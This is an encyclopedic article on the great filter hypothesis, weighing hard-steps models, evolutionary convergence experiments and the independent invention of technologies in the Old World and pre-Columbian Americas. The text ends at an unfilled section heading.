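# Convergent technological evolution and the great filter hypothesis

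## What is the great filter, and where does shared technology enter the argument?

The great filter is whatever makes it so unlikely that lifeless matter will give rise to a civilisation that spreads visibly through space. The economist Robin Hanson introduced the term in his essay *The Great Filter* (1998), which starts from the absence of any confirmed sign of extraterrestrial technology. This absence is called the Great Silence, or the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked colleagues over lunch in 1950 where everybody was. Supercluster's *What Has SETI's Breakthrough Listen Achieved After 10 Years?* reported in November 2026 that Breakthrough Listen, a $100 million search with radio and optical telescopes, had found no confirmed sign in its first ten years.

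Between the mid-1970s and the early 1980s, before Hanson, the physicists Michael Hart and Frank Tipler concluded from the silence that extraterrestrial civilisations do not exist. They reasoned that any such civilisation would have had time to develop advanced computing, spaceflight and machines that copy themselves, and would have reached Earth long ago, as Williams (2026) recounts in *David Kipping Has a New Take on the Existence of Advanced Life*. Hanson asked what the same silence implies about our own future.

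### Hanson's inference

Hanson's reasoning begins with life on Earth, which has tended to fill every niche it could reach. Only a few members of one species need to try a new niche for life to spread there. Humans have behaved in much the same way, so some of our descendants will probably try to settle other planets and then other stars. Hanson gave them a better than one in a thousand chance of reaching an "explosive" point within a million years, after which they would expand at close to the speed of light. Settlers on that scale would rebuild what they found, for instance by surrounding stars with solar collectors, and observers elsewhere would notice. Yet astronomers explain the planets, stars and galaxies around us very well with physics alone. Hanson concluded that none of the billion trillion stars in our past universe has produced such an explosion.

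He then laid out the path from dead matter to that point in nine steps:

1. A suitable star system, with organic compounds
2. Something that reproduces, such as RNA
3. Simple single-celled life
4. Complex single-celled life
5. Sex
6. Life with many cells
7. Animals with big brains that use tools
8. Humanity's present stage
9. An explosion of colonisation

The silence implies that at least one of these steps is much less likely than it looks. Biologists have a plausible account of each early step, and technological optimists have one of the last step, but these accounts cannot all be right. Hanson did not mean the list to be complete. Finding a different route from dead matter to an expanding civilisation would not remove the problem, because the barrier on our own route would then have to be even larger.

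### Behind us or ahead of us

An early filter lies before humanity's present stage, and a late filter lies after it. Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026) explain in *The Great Filter*, a symposium paper that shares Hanson's title, that astronomers should expect to find different things in each case. If the filter is early, few planets get as far as Earth has, but those that do face no comparable obstacle afterwards. If it is late, planets with life should be abundant, and civilisations like ours should have arisen on many of them and then vanished. We might still miss those civilisations, because technology at our level is hard to detect from a distance and may last only briefly by astronomical standards.

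Early and late filters together must fully explain why we see no other civilisations, so if we assume the past steps were easier, we must assume the future ones are harder. If one star in a million had produced a civilisation like ours, 10²² stars would have produced 10¹⁶ of them. If none has visibly expanded, the odds against any one of them doing so must be at least about 10¹⁶ to one, and we would have to apply those odds to ourselves. Hanson therefore concluded that the easier it was for life to reach our stage, the worse our prospects are.

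In *Where Are They?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2008) applied the great filter argument to Mars and hoped that no life would be found there. If life had started independently on two planets in one solar system, it must have started millions of times across the galaxy, so the origin of life could not be the filter. Fossils of a complex animal would be worse news than fossils of bacteria, because they would rule out more of the steps we have already passed and make it more likely that the filter is still ahead of us.

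Bostrom argues that we can't infer that intelligent life is easy to produce from the fact that it arose on Earth, the one planet we have studied closely. That evidence suffers from an observer selection effect, a bias that arises because only places that produced observers get observed from within. Everyone who asks how common intelligent life is lives on a planet where it appeared, whether it appears on a large share of suitable planets or on one in a million billion, so our existence fits both hypotheses equally well.

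The timing of events on Earth is also a poor guide to how hard each step was. Hanson imagined someone with one hour to open, by trial and error, five locks that would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Nearly every attempt fails, but in the few that succeed, the 10-hour and 100-hour locks each take about 0.24 hours on average, so nobody could tell from the times which was harder. Evolution may have involved several similarly hard steps, meaning transitions whose expected waiting time is much longer than a planet stays habitable. On a planet that completed all of its hard steps in time, each would appear to have taken about equally long.

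Hanson suspected that most of the filter lies in these biological steps. But as Bostrom pointed out, intelligent life might be extremely unlikely both to arise and to last.

### Why a technology makes a better filter than an asteroid

Many familiar disasters are too weak to be a late filter. Bostrom considered the collapse of societies such as the Roman Empire or the Maya, which delays a civilisation by a few hundred or a few thousand years. Some planets are billions of years older than Earth, so a species there could have collapsed a thousand times and still have arrived here hundreds of millions of years ago. A late filter would have to be an existential catastrophe, meaning one that wipes out intelligent life on a planet or permanently and drastically limits its potential.

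Asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes might well be that destructive, but they strike at random. Even if they destroyed many civilisations, some would escape and could go on to settle the galaxy. Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and Schwieterman (2020) stress in *Observational Constraints on the Great Filter* that whatever prevents settlement must apply in every planetary system, since a single exception would lead to a visibly settled galaxy.

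Luck plays a smaller role if the danger comes from something that civilisations discover for themselves. Bostrom thought it not far-fetched that there is some possible technology that virtually all sufficiently advanced civilisations eventually discover (the universality condition) and whose discovery almost always leads to existential disaster (the lethality condition). His list of existential risks includes several from technology: nuclear war with far larger arsenals than today's, an engineered superbug, weapons based on advanced nanotechnology, superintelligent AI with destructive goals, and experiments in high-energy physics. He did not claim that any of them meets both conditions. A risk can be serious on Earth but still destroy too few civilisations to explain why the galaxy appears silent.

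The disaster must also leave behind nothing that expands or that we could see from afar (the invisibility condition). According to the great filter topic page on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, we see no ruins or other traces in the sky, so a catastrophe that would leave such traces is probably not the filter. The page also cites the researcher Katja Grace's point that a disaster that destroyed everyone in the observable universe at once cannot be the filter, because we are still here.

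### What civilisations would have to share

The universality condition is a claim about technological convergence, the independent arrival of separate societies or civilisations at the same technological capability. Being independent is a stricter requirement than being separate. *The Octopus, the Dolphin and Us* illustrates this with chimpanzees and gorillas. They are intelligent and are separate species from us, but they add no information about how easily intelligence evolves because they share recent ancestors with us. In the same way, two societies that learned a technique from a common teacher count as one discovery.

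Contingency, which works against convergence, is the dependence of an outcome on particular earlier events, so that a different history would have produced a different result. In *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, the biologists Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018) connect it with path dependence, which they find in systems where several routes lead from the same starting point to several possible outcomes, and each event changes the odds of what follows. In technology, path dependence is the degree to which earlier choices determine later ones.

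Two societies can converge on a capability, which is what a technology lets its users do, without converging on an implementation, which is the particular design that does it. Keeping food cold is a capability. Ice boxes, ammonia refrigerators and chlorofluorocarbon refrigerators are implementations of it, and only the chlorofluorocarbon model damages the ozone layer, so two societies could both keep food cold without sharing that hazard. Similarly, Blount and colleagues describe how woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur, both feed by digging grubs out of dead wood, although one has a beak and the other has fingers. The argument for a technological filter therefore depends on whether the danger comes from the capability, which many civilisations might share, or only from one way of achieving it.

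Convergence also enters the argument in two less obvious places. One is the definition of a civilisation "at our level". In letters exchanged with the astronomer Charles Lineweaver in the magazine Inference (2022), Hanson defined that level by two technologies, control of nuclear power and the practice of spaceflight. In a later post, *Our Level In the Great Filter*, he allowed that one might add computers. He wrote that a good definition should include Earth today, that almost every civilisation that became visible should once have met it, and that few should die out while at that level. He thought the exact list of technologies made little difference. Even so, the definition assumes that civilisations on their way to the stars acquire roughly the same few technologies at roughly the same stage.

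Shared technology also enters the argument through the expectation that survivors would spread. Hart and Tipler took it for granted that other civilisations would develop computing, spaceflight and self-replicating probes, which build copies of themselves from local material and send them onward. This is also a claim about convergence, but on useful technologies rather than deadly ones.

### The argument in six premises

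Put together, the case for a technological filter in our future runs like this:

1. Technological civilisations arise often.
2. They converge on certain technologies, however different their histories.
3. At least one of those technologies destroys nearly all of them before they spread through space.
4. The destruction leaves nothing that expands or that we could see from afar.
5. Any civilisation that survived would have spread, and we would have seen it.
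6. Humanity is typical of civilisations at its stage.

If all six premises hold, humanity will probably discover the technology and will probably not survive it. Premises 1 and 5, combined with the Great Silence, imply that something stops almost all civilizations. Premises 2, 3 and 4 describe what stops them, and premise 6 extends the result to humanity. People who reject premise 1 are left with an early filter, while those who reject premise 5 can explain the silence without any disaster.

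Every premise is disputed. On premise 1, *Persistence of Technosignatures* (2019) observes that optimists about the evolution of intelligence usually favor convergence and pessimists contingency, and that biologists have not settled that debate. Lineweaver favors contingency, seeing human intelligence as the product of one quirky lineage, with no general pressure on other species to acquire it. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* approaches the premise through probability and concludes that a lack of obvious aliens is only weak evidence that we are doomed.

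Premise 2 has drawn less attention, although researchers who listen for radio signals assume something like it when they expect other species to have built transmitters. The review *SETI in 2020* (2021) reports Döbler's objection that it is problematic to assume many species follow a common path of technological development.

Hanson doubted premise 3 in its strong form. He thought it possible, though unlikely, that only one world in a million at our stage escapes nuclear war or ecological disaster, and noted that even this would leave most of the filter unexplained. He was more critical of astronomers who expected every surviving civilisation to give up expansion for ethical reasons. Their explanation works only if it holds almost without exception, and they gave no reason to expect that.

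The dispute over premise 4 is mostly about artificial intelligence. If AI replaced its makers, it might travel through space in their place. Hanson made this point in *How the 'Great Filter' could affect tech advances in space* (2014), and *The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard* bases its whole argument on it. That paper argues that an AI could easily colonise the universe, so the filter must come before anyone develops one.

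The objections to premise 5 are the most varied. Haqq-Misra and colleagues list technological, economic, political, moral, biological and physical reasons why even advanced civilisations might never settle a galaxy. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) supposes that technology has a ceiling, with no further leap as large as the harnessing of electricity, and that a modest number of civilisations in our galaxy are near it. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026), civilisations do expand, but slowly and with few noticeable signs. Some critics deny that there is a silence to explain, arguing that the search has barely begun. Wilman and colleagues answer that an explosion of the kind Hanson described would have been obvious by now.

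That leaves premise 6. Bostrom saw no reason to expect us to be luckier than most other species at our stage. In his letter to Inference, Hanson treated Earth as a random draw from the planets that reach our level, giving more weight to planets where success was more likely. Lineweaver replied that there is no such group to draw from. He argued that a class of "advanced life" that excludes chimpanzees, our closest relatives, contains only one species by definition, and asked whether anyone who set humans aside would still rank dogs or red oaks by level.

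## Does biological evolution repeat itself, and would it produce toolmakers elsewhere?

Two planets can arrive at the same technology only if both have produced toolmakers. How often that happens depends on how far evolution repeats itself when it starts again under different conditions. Biologists disagree about this, and much of the debate goes back to a thought experiment that the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould published in 1989.

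### Replaying the tape of life

Gould's book *Wonderful Life* is about the Burgess Shale, a bed of marine fossils about 508 million years old. Many of its animals had body plans unlike anything alive today, and only a few of those plans survived. Gould imagined rewinding the tape of life to the distant past and letting it run again. He expected life to turn out radically different each time, and doubted that a million replays would produce anything like humans. *A network analysis of early arthropod evolution* quotes a passage in which he calls the whole series of events "utterly unpredictable and quite unrepeatable". He didn't think evolution was random, though, since a historian could explain each event afterwards.

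Blount and colleagues point out that Gould described his thought experiment of replaying the tape of life in two ways, sometimes with identical starting conditions and sometimes with a small detail changed at the start. Other planets are a harder test of whether evolution repeats itself than either version, because their starting conditions may differ from Earth's in almost every detail.

Simon Conway Morris, a palaeontologist who had worked on the same fossils, came to the opposite view. His case rests on biological convergence, in which separate lineages evolve the same feature. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) cites a count suggesting that image-forming eyes have evolved perhaps 40 times. If only a few designs work well, natural selection will keep producing them, whatever accidents happen on the way.

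In *Life's Solution: Inevitable Humans in a Lonely Universe* (2003), Conway Morris argued that evolution would tend to produce something like us on a suitable planet, but that suitable planets are rare. So someone can believe strongly in both convergence and an early filter, as long as the filter comes before evolution begins.

### Twelve populations of bacteria

A year before Gould's book appeared, the microbiologist Richard Lenski began a small version of the experiment that Gould thought nobody could run. He founded 12 populations from a single clone of the gut bacterium *E. coli* and grew them all in the same solution, which contained a limited amount of glucose. Each day the laboratory dilutes every population a hundredfold in fresh solution, and every 500 generations it freezes samples that researchers can later revive. The experiment had passed 65,000 generations when Blount and colleagues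 reviewed it in 2018.

The 12 populations have mostly changed in the same ways. All of them grow faster than their ancestor, have larger cells and are much fitter in the flask. Useful mutations have often occurred in the same genes in different populations, though rarely at the same position in the DNA.

The one large exception involves citrate, which the solution also contains but *E. coli* normally can't feed on when oxygen is present. After more than 31,000 generations, one population gained the ability to feed on it, and its numbers rose several-fold. The other 11 still couldn't after 65,000 generations, although it would have helped them greatly.

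Citrate use might have depended on a single, extremely rare mutation that could have occurred in any population at any time, or on earlier mutations that only this population had. Blount and colleagues restarted the population from frozen samples taken at 16 points in its history and replayed its evolution thousands of times. If one rare mutation were enough, citrate use should have reappeared as readily from early samples as from late ones. It reappeared only in replays that began at generation 20,000 or later, so some earlier change must have made it more likely.

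Later work found that citrate use would have slightly helped the original ancestor, but any early citrate-eaters would have lost out to cells that were rapidly getting better at using glucose. Those glucose adaptations then made citrate use harmful. Further mutations, some of which seem to have helped the cells feed on a by-product of glucose, made it slightly helpful again. By then, competition had eased enough for citrate-eaters to survive and improve.

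This is contingency in Gould's sense, but how much it mattered depended on the environment. Another laboratory later obtained new citrate-eating bacteria by applying prolonged and intense selection. The ability was therefore difficult to evolve in Lenski's flasks, but less difficult where selection favored almost nothing else.

A related experiment tested whether selection can erase the effects of different histories. Researchers took a clone from each of Lenski's 12 populations after they had evolved on glucose for 2,000 generations. They founded three new populations from each clone and fed them maltose, another sugar. At first, some of the new populations did much better than others. After 1,000 more generations, nearly all had reached similar fitness.

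Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 evolution experiments on 17 species and found that such convergence has limits. Populations tended to end up with similar fitness, but their traits often differed more, and their genes more still. Populations also converged less if they had evolved apart for longer or in more different environments. Lenski's populations had been apart for 2,000 generations before the move to maltose, whereas life on another planet would probably share no ancestor with us.

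### Why related lineages count for less

The philosopher Russell Powell draws a similar lesson from convergence in nature. When related lineages evolve the same feature, they use machinery inherited from a common ancestor, so the repetition is weaker evidence than it seems that the feature would evolve elsewhere. Suppose two animals inherit the same light-sensitive proteins, and each later evolves an eye. Although the eyes evolved separately, both depend on proteins that evolved only once. On a planet without those proteins, eyes might never evolve.

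*Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation* describes Conte and colleagues' finding that the longer ago two lineages split, the less often they evolve the same trait through the same genes. *Mechanistic constraint and evolutionary history matter for the origin of innovation* argues that distant relatives are less likely to converge at all, because they already differ and chance events make them differ more.

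Lineweaver applies the argument to all complex life in Inference's *A Lonely Universe* (2022). Eyes, wings and many-celled bodies each evolved many times on Earth, but only among the eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus. Hundreds of other major lineages have had billions of years to evolve such features, and none has. Lineweaver infers that the early eukaryotes acquired something that made all of these features possible. Some people expect to find the same features on other planets because they evolved so often here. If Lineweaver is right, that repetition shows what eukaryotes tend to evolve, but not how often eukaryotes arise on a planet.

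### Innovations that seem to have happened once

The palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij asked whether events like the origin of eukaryotes were really unique. According to UC Davis' *Life, the Remake*, he compared 23 innovations that biologists thought had evolved only once, including the genetic code, sex, feathers and human language, with 55 that had evolved repeatedly. The supposedly unique ones were significantly more likely to be over 540 million years old.

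Vermeij thought this was because evidence disappears over time. He looked at groups that had evolved a repeated innovation fairly recently, such as the labral tooth, which some marine snails use to attack prey. Among those with a fossil record, 50 to 75% had five or fewer species, and a group that small can easily die out. If ten lineages evolve the same feature and nine vanish without leaving fossils, the feature will look unique to the tenth. Even if two close relatives survive, billions of years of mutation can erase the genetic differences that would show they acquired the feature separately.

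Mills and colleagues illustrate the problem with an amoeba. Plants and algae photosynthesise using structures descended from bacteria that one of their ancestors took in more than a billion years ago. Biologists widely regarded this as a unique event until they recognised that the amoeba *Paulinella chromatophora* had also acquired photosynthetic bacteria, 90 to 140 million years ago. Photosynthetic *Paulinella* has three known species, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If the amoebae had appeared and died out a billion years ago, we would almost certainly not know that the event had happened twice.

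Vermeij's comparison shows how we could have missed such repeats, but it doesn't establish that we missed any, because the same pattern would appear if the oldest innovations were also the hardest to evolve.

An innovation can also be unique because the first lineage to acquire it prevented others from evolving it. Bacteria evolved two ways of living on light, one using chlorophyll and the other using a pigment called retinal. Chlorophyll systems make better use of the available light, while retinal systems make better use of the cell's protein, so neither has displaced the other, but together they leave little opportunity for a third to evolve. *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy* suggests that life itself and the eukaryotic cell may look unique for the same reason.

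A species can destroy the conditions that produced it. The biologists William Bains and Dirk Schulze-Makuch call this "pulling up the ladder". For example, life probably began in an environment without oxygen and later added oxygen to the air.

If this kind of blocking explains why an event happened only once on Earth, it could still be common across the galaxy, because a competitor on Earth can't prevent anything from evolving on another planet.

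### Would anything else become an engineer?

These explanations work less well for technology. Vermeij's appeal to lost lineages is most plausible for very old innovations, but Lineweaver dates human-like intelligence to only about 100,000 years ago.

Lineweaver builds on the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson, who argued in *The Nonprevalence of Humanoids* (1964) that we should not expect humanlike beings elsewhere. Simpson held that evolution was heading towards humans only in the sense that it produced them, just as it produced orchids and fleas. Lineweaver adds that the closer an innovation lies to the tip of a branch on the tree of life, the fewer species share it. Human-like intelligence lies at the tip and belongs to one species. Our relatives on Earth would be the best candidates to develop it too, and none of them has. He compares estimating the odds of intelligence on other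 planets from our own history to using the Great Vowel Shift, a change in English pronunciation, to predict when languages on other planets will change.

This argument depends on how narrowly we define the trait. Almost any feature is unique if the definition includes enough detail. Mills and colleagues review the separate abilities that make up human intelligence and find precursors of all of them in other animals. Crows use tools, and wolves can follow another animal's gaze. Octopuses use tools too, although their last common ancestor with us was probably a tiny marine worm. But these abilities have combined to produce advanced technology only in humans, and passing the technological filter requires that combination.

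Mills and colleagues suggest that even the combination may have evolved more than once, among our extinct relatives, and that modern humans then drove the others out. Neanderthals are the obvious example. But by Powell's standard, they would add little evidence that evolution repeats itself, because they inherited nearly everything we did.

Bains and Schulze-Makuch (2016) seem to take the opposite side in *The Cosmic Zoo*. They expect complex life, by which they mean plants, fungi and animals or their equivalents, wherever life has a stable and large enough environment. They agree with Gould that a replay would not produce humans, but they think it would produce the same functions. To judge how likely an innovation is, they ask which of three processes led to it:

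- **Critical path:** the innovation follows reliably once certain conditions exist, and those conditions only need time.
- **Many paths:** many different combinations of chance events lead to the same function, so it will appear sooner or later.
- **Random walk:** the innovation needs something so improbable that the planet may become uninhabitable first.

An innovation that has evolved many times can't be a random walk. Bains and Schulze-Makuch count at least ten separate origins of image-forming vision, and they compare counting origins to judging a coin by watching many tosses. They conclude that most steps from the first cells to animals were likely. Lineweaver's objection applies here too, because all these origins of vision are in a single branch of life.

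They make exceptions, though, for the origin of life, because nobody knows how it happened, and for technological intelligence. So they disagree with Lineweaver about whether other planets have animals, but agree that toolmakers could be rare.

### Why the time a step took does not show how hard it was

We can't estimate how likely an event is by counting repeats if it happened only once. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter tried to use timing instead. He noticed that humans appeared about 5 billion years after Earth formed, and that the Sun's stable lifetime, which he took as the limit for life on Earth, is about 10 billion years. These figures are surprisingly close if, as he assumed, the pace of evolution is unrelated to the ageing of the Sun.

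Carter then considered how long intelligent observers would take to evolve, on average, if a planet stayed habitable forever. If the answer were much less than 10 billion years, we should have appeared much earlier. If it were about 10 billion years, the match would be a coincidence. If it were much more, most planets would run out of time, and the few that produced observers would usually do so after much of the available time had passed. Carter chose the last option and concluded that our evolution must have included at least one hard step.

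In Hanson's one-hour example, when someone does open all five locks, the 10-hour lock takes about as long on average as the 100-hour lock. In any given minute, the 10-hour lock has about a 1 in 600 chance of opening, and the 100-hour lock about a 1 in 6,000 chance. The probability that the 10-hour lock opens after 12 minutes and the 100-hour lock 30 minutes later is therefore about 1/600 × 1/6,000. The probability is the same if the 10-hour lock takes 30 minutes and the 100-hour lock takes 12. Making a lock harder makes success rarer without favouring any particular timing, so every way of dividing up the hour is about equally likely.

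The same reasoning works for any number of hard steps. Let *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on up to *f*ₙ be the chances per unit of time of completing each of *n* steps, and let *W* be the time available. If all the steps are hard, the probability density for any set of durations that fits into *W* is about *f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₙ, whatever the durations are. Adding up all the possibilities gives the total chance of success:

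*f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₙ × *W*ⁿ / *n*!

Dividing the density by this total gives the distribution of durations among the successes. The *f* terms cancel, so this distribution doesn't depend on how hard each step was. On average, each step takes *W*/(*n* + 1), and the same amount of time is left over at the end.

Easy steps, by contrast, take about as long as they normally would. In Hanson's example, the locks that normally take 0.01 and 0.1 hours open in 0.0096 and 0.075 hours on average, and about 0.24 hours remain at the end. A step that finished quickly may therefore have been easy or hard, and one that took half a billion years might normally take five billion years or five trillion.

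This is why the early appearance of life on Earth is weak evidence that life starts easily. Lineweaver and Tamara Davis argued in 2002 that it was good evidence. Lineweaver defends the idea by imagining a crow with 50 minutes to solve a set of puzzles. The puzzles it solves fastest are presumably the easiest. In a letter to Inference, Hanson objected that this reasoning fails if we look only at successes. It would work for a researcher who watched every crow, but we are more like someone who hears only about the crows that solved every puzzle. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) makes the same point about the origin of life, calling its early date a selection effect and not a measurement of how fast life tends to arise.

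The model can, however, suggest how many hard steps there were. If Earth is habitable for 10 billion years and we appeared after 4.5 billion, the best fit is one step. More recent estimates put the habitable total at only 5 or 6 billion years, so we appeared near the end. Watson (2025) writes in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* that this fits three to six steps. Hanson estimated seven to nine from the fossil record.

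In 2021, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues analyzed when life, eukaryotes, sexual reproduction and intelligence arose on Earth. They concluded that these transitions would normally take longer than Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. Lineweaver notes that this result no longer holds if life began twice on Earth, or if it appeared within about 10 million years of the planet becoming habitable.

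### Was life waiting for luck or for oxygen?

Carter rejected the possibility that intelligence evolves quickly because he couldn't think of anything that would have delayed it. Mills and colleagues argue that the environment delayed it. Earth's surface has changed enormously over its history, and they think each major innovation had to wait until the environment allowed it. If they are right, there may have been no hard steps.

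Their main example is oxygen. The highest permanent settlements suggest that people need at least 53 to 59% of the oxygen in today's air. Open fires need about 88%, so combustion-based industry would need at least that much. Oxygen settled near its present level only about 400 to 420 million years ago. For the first 91% of its history, then, Earth could not reliably have supported people or such industry. Eukaryotes need far less oxygen, probably between 0.001 and 0.4% of today's level, but even that was unavailable until about 2.2 to 2.4 billion years ago, or perhaps a little earlier.

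The evidence is less clear for animals, which may need only 0.1 to 1% of today's oxygen level. By some estimates, the air had that much hundreds of millions of years before the first animal fossils. If so, something other than low oxygen delayed animals. Mills and colleagues present their model as a testable alternative to hard steps and don't claim to have disproved them.

Hanson replied in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He accepted that any particular innovation might have been delayed until the environment allowed it, but thought the overall pattern still needed explaining. The gaps between the major changes are roughly equal, and about as long as the billion or so years that Earth has left. Hard steps would produce that pattern, while a series of environmental delays would produce it only by coincidence.

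The even spacing is weaker evidence than Hanson suggests. The gaps between the five most popular candidates for hard steps average 0.84 billion years, but the longest are two to three times the shortest. The model allows so much variation that many other sequences would also fit it. Researchers also use even spacing to choose the candidates. Watson says they should be well spread through Earth's history, and he rejects clusters of early events partly because they are too close together. A list chosen this way will look evenly spaced whether or not the model is correct.

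Hanson's other objection matters more for the great filter. Mills and colleagues expect that if there are no hard steps, signs of technology will be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. In that case, Hanson argues, almost the entire filter must lie between our present stage and a visible, expanding civilisation. Mills and colleagues can reject this conclusion because they don't accept that the lack of evidence for alien civilisations needs explaining.

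Watson tries to combine the two approaches by keeping the hard steps but adding the time Earth took to respond to them. Oxygen-releasing photosynthesis evolved about half a billion years before oxygen built up in the air, and more than a billion years passed between the first eukaryotes and the spread of large animals. Once he allows for these delays, only two or three hard steps fit.

Observations with telescopes may show which of these views is right. Watson expects astronomers to find some planets with atmospheres like that of the early Earth, but probably none with the oxygen-rich air that came later. Mills and colleagues expect both kinds to be common, with the oxygen-rich ones among the older planets. Finding oxygen would not show that anything there makes tools.

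### Many routes, or two narrow ones

The hard-steps model follows a single path from simple chemistry to humans. Critics object that evolution branches and might reach intelligence by a vast number of other routes. In *The great filter, branching histories, and unlikely events* (2012), the mathematician David Aldous calls the great filter theory highly speculative, but argues mathematically that this objection "has no force".

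The lock example suggests that extra routes to intelligence increase its chance of evolving without changing what we can infer from the timing. If a building has a thousand doors, each with its own set of hard locks, someone is more likely to get in than if there were only one door. But if success is still rare, whoever gets in will have spent about equally long on each of the hard locks on their own door. The total chance across all the routes could still be tiny, or large enough that intelligence is common.

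Since timing can't show which steps were hard, another approach is to look for a reason a step would be hard. Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) propose one in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*. They argue that the biggest obstacles were the origins of the genetic code and symbolic language. These are close to the two steps Carter first suggested, the genetic code and a final breakthrough in the development of the brain. Neither appears as a separate step in Hanson's list of nine.

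A code is hard to develop, Prokopenko and colleagues argue, because it is useless without something to read it. The molecules that translate genes into proteins are themselves encoded in genes, so the code and its translator depend on each other. They call a transition an algorithmic bottleneck if symbols come to stand for something, a mechanism exists to interpret them, and the symbols help to specify or maintain that mechanism. All three must arise together and remain stable. The researchers compare the process mathematically to a saddle, where only a narrow path leads through and small disturbances push a population off to either side. Populations that miss the path may settle into a stable state and never develop a code.

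If they are right about language, a planet could have many clever animals and still no technology. But their proposal is a conjecture. Their analysis suggests that such narrow paths may exist, but it doesn't suggest that our ancestors had to follow one or estimate what share of species would get through. Vermeij included human language in his study of unique innovations and concluded the opposite, that language is such a good idea that it would evolve again, at a different time and in a somewhat different form.

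## Do separated human societies invent the same technologies?

Toolmakers on different planets might develop very different tools. The technology writer Kevin Kelly concedes in *Progression of the Inevitable* that proving an invention inevitable would require running history more than once and getting the same result each time. The Americas are the closest thing we have to a second run, because people lived there for well over 10,000 years with almost no contact with the rest of the world.

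### The Old World and the Americas before 1492

People came to the Americas from Siberia at least 15,000 years ago, when everyone on Earth still lived by hunting and gathering. They brought fire, sewn clothing and stone toolmaking, so none of those counts as a separate invention. Rising seas then covered the land they had crossed. Norse sailors reached Newfoundland in about AD 1000, and Polynesians probably met South Americans about two centuries later, but neither meeting seems to have brought the Americas any major technology. If a technology newer than the crossing appears in both the Americas and the Old World, people probably invented it separately in each.

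These are approximate dates for the earliest good evidence of each technology:

| Technology | Old World | Americas |
|---|---|---|
| Farming | 9500 BC, Southwest Asia | 8000 BC, Mexico |
| Copper smelting | 5000 BC, Balkans and Iran | After 1000 BC, Andes |
| Cities | 3500 BC, Mesopotamia | 2600 BC, Peru |
| Wheeled vehicles | 3500 BC, Mesopotamia and eastern Europe | None |
| Writing | 3300 BC, Mesopotamia | 900 to 500 BC, Mexico |
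| 365-day calendar | 2500 BC, Egypt | By 200 BC, Mexico |
| Iron smelting | Common after 1200 BC, Near East | None |
| Gunpowder | AD 850, China | None |

Farming is the clearest example. Independent Media Institute's *The Surprising Ways Inventions and Ideas Spread in Ancient Prehistory* (2024) describes it as an independent invention and notes that each region farmed its own species: rice in China, potatoes and alpacas in South America, and pearl millet in West Africa. This variety suggests independent invention because people who learn farming from their neighbours usually take the neighbours' seeds as well.

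The similar dates are less impressive. Modern humans have existed for about 300,000 years. As far as anyone knows, they began farming only in the last 12,000, in several regions within a few thousand years of each other. Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger argued in 2001 that ice-age climates were too dry and changeable for farming, and that the end of the ice age made it possible in many places at once. Mills and colleagues proposed a similar environmental delay for evolution. If the same change in climate made farming possible in both hemispheres, the similar dates are weak evidence of how long another species would take.

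The order of inventions also differed. The Maya wrote, calculated with a zero and tracked Venus for centuries before they had much metal. The Inca made bronze and governed some ten million people, but they kept records on knotted cords, and nobody has shown that they had a script. The Egyptians and Maya both used a 365-day calendar with five extra days at the end of the year, but the Egyptians divided the other 360 days into 12 months of 30, while the Maya, who counted in twenties, divided them into 18 months of 20.

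According to *Ten Thousand Revolutions* (Denning 2006), the archaeologist Bruce Trigger compared seven early civilisations and found too many similarities to attribute social evolution to contingency, but too many differences to attribute it to convergence.

### Why the Americas had no carts, iron or guns

Potters in Mexico made small clay animals with axles and wheels during the first millennium AD, so people there had thought of the wheel, but nobody seems to have built a full-sized vehicle.

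The usual explanation is a lack of animals to pull carts. In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), Jared Diamond counted 14 species of large mammal domesticated before the twentieth century, 13 of them from the Old World. The other was the ancestor of the llama. Llamas carry light loads but don't pull carts, and they lived in the Andes, thousands of kilometres from the wheeled toys.

This can't be the whole explanation, because one person can push a wheelbarrow. But Europeans used carts for more than 4,000 years before wheelbarrows became common. *King Kong and Cold Fusion* (Mokyr 2001) lists the wheelbarrow among inventions that earlier societies could easily have made but never thought of.

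Both American continents have plenty of iron ore, and Olmec artisans in Mexico were polishing it into mirrors around 1000 BC, so a shortage of ore doesn't explain why people there didn't smelt iron. The harder part is extracting the metal. Copper melts at just under 1,100°C, so a good furnace produces a liquid that people can pour. Iron melts only above 1,500°C. Early ironworkers heated the ore with charcoal to about 1,200°C, then hammered the waste out of the spongy lump that remained. Someone used to pouring copper might well have thrown the lump away.

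In the Old World, nearly 4,000 years passed between the first copper smelting and the common use of iron. Andean metalworkers had been smelting copper for perhaps 2,500 years when the Spanish arrived, so they may just have needed more time to develop ironworking.

Chinese alchemists discovered gunpowder in the ninth century, and knowledge of it reached Europe by the thirteenth. As far as we know, nobody else in the Old World invented it, although charcoal, sulphur and saltpetre were available across much of Eurasia. Its absence from the Americas is therefore weak evidence against convergence. Mokyr uses the term "singleton techniques" for methods whose users understand little beyond the fact that they work. People usually find such techniques by accident, which makes them poor candidates for convergence.

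Population may matter more than any single missing ingredient, because more people means more potential inventors. Estimates of the population of the Americas in 1492 range from under 10 million to over 100 million, with many near 50 or 60 million, while the Old World had around 400 million people.

The economist Michael Kremer turned this into a rough test in 1993. After the ice age, rising seas left five regions largely cut off from one another: the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania, and small Flinders Island, north of Tasmania. By 1500, their ranking by technology matched their ranking by size. The people of Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier. Five cases can't separate the effect of population from those of animals and climate, but the pattern is what we would expect if the Americas were developing in much the same direction as the Old World, only more slowly.

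### Stone tools, and what small populations lose

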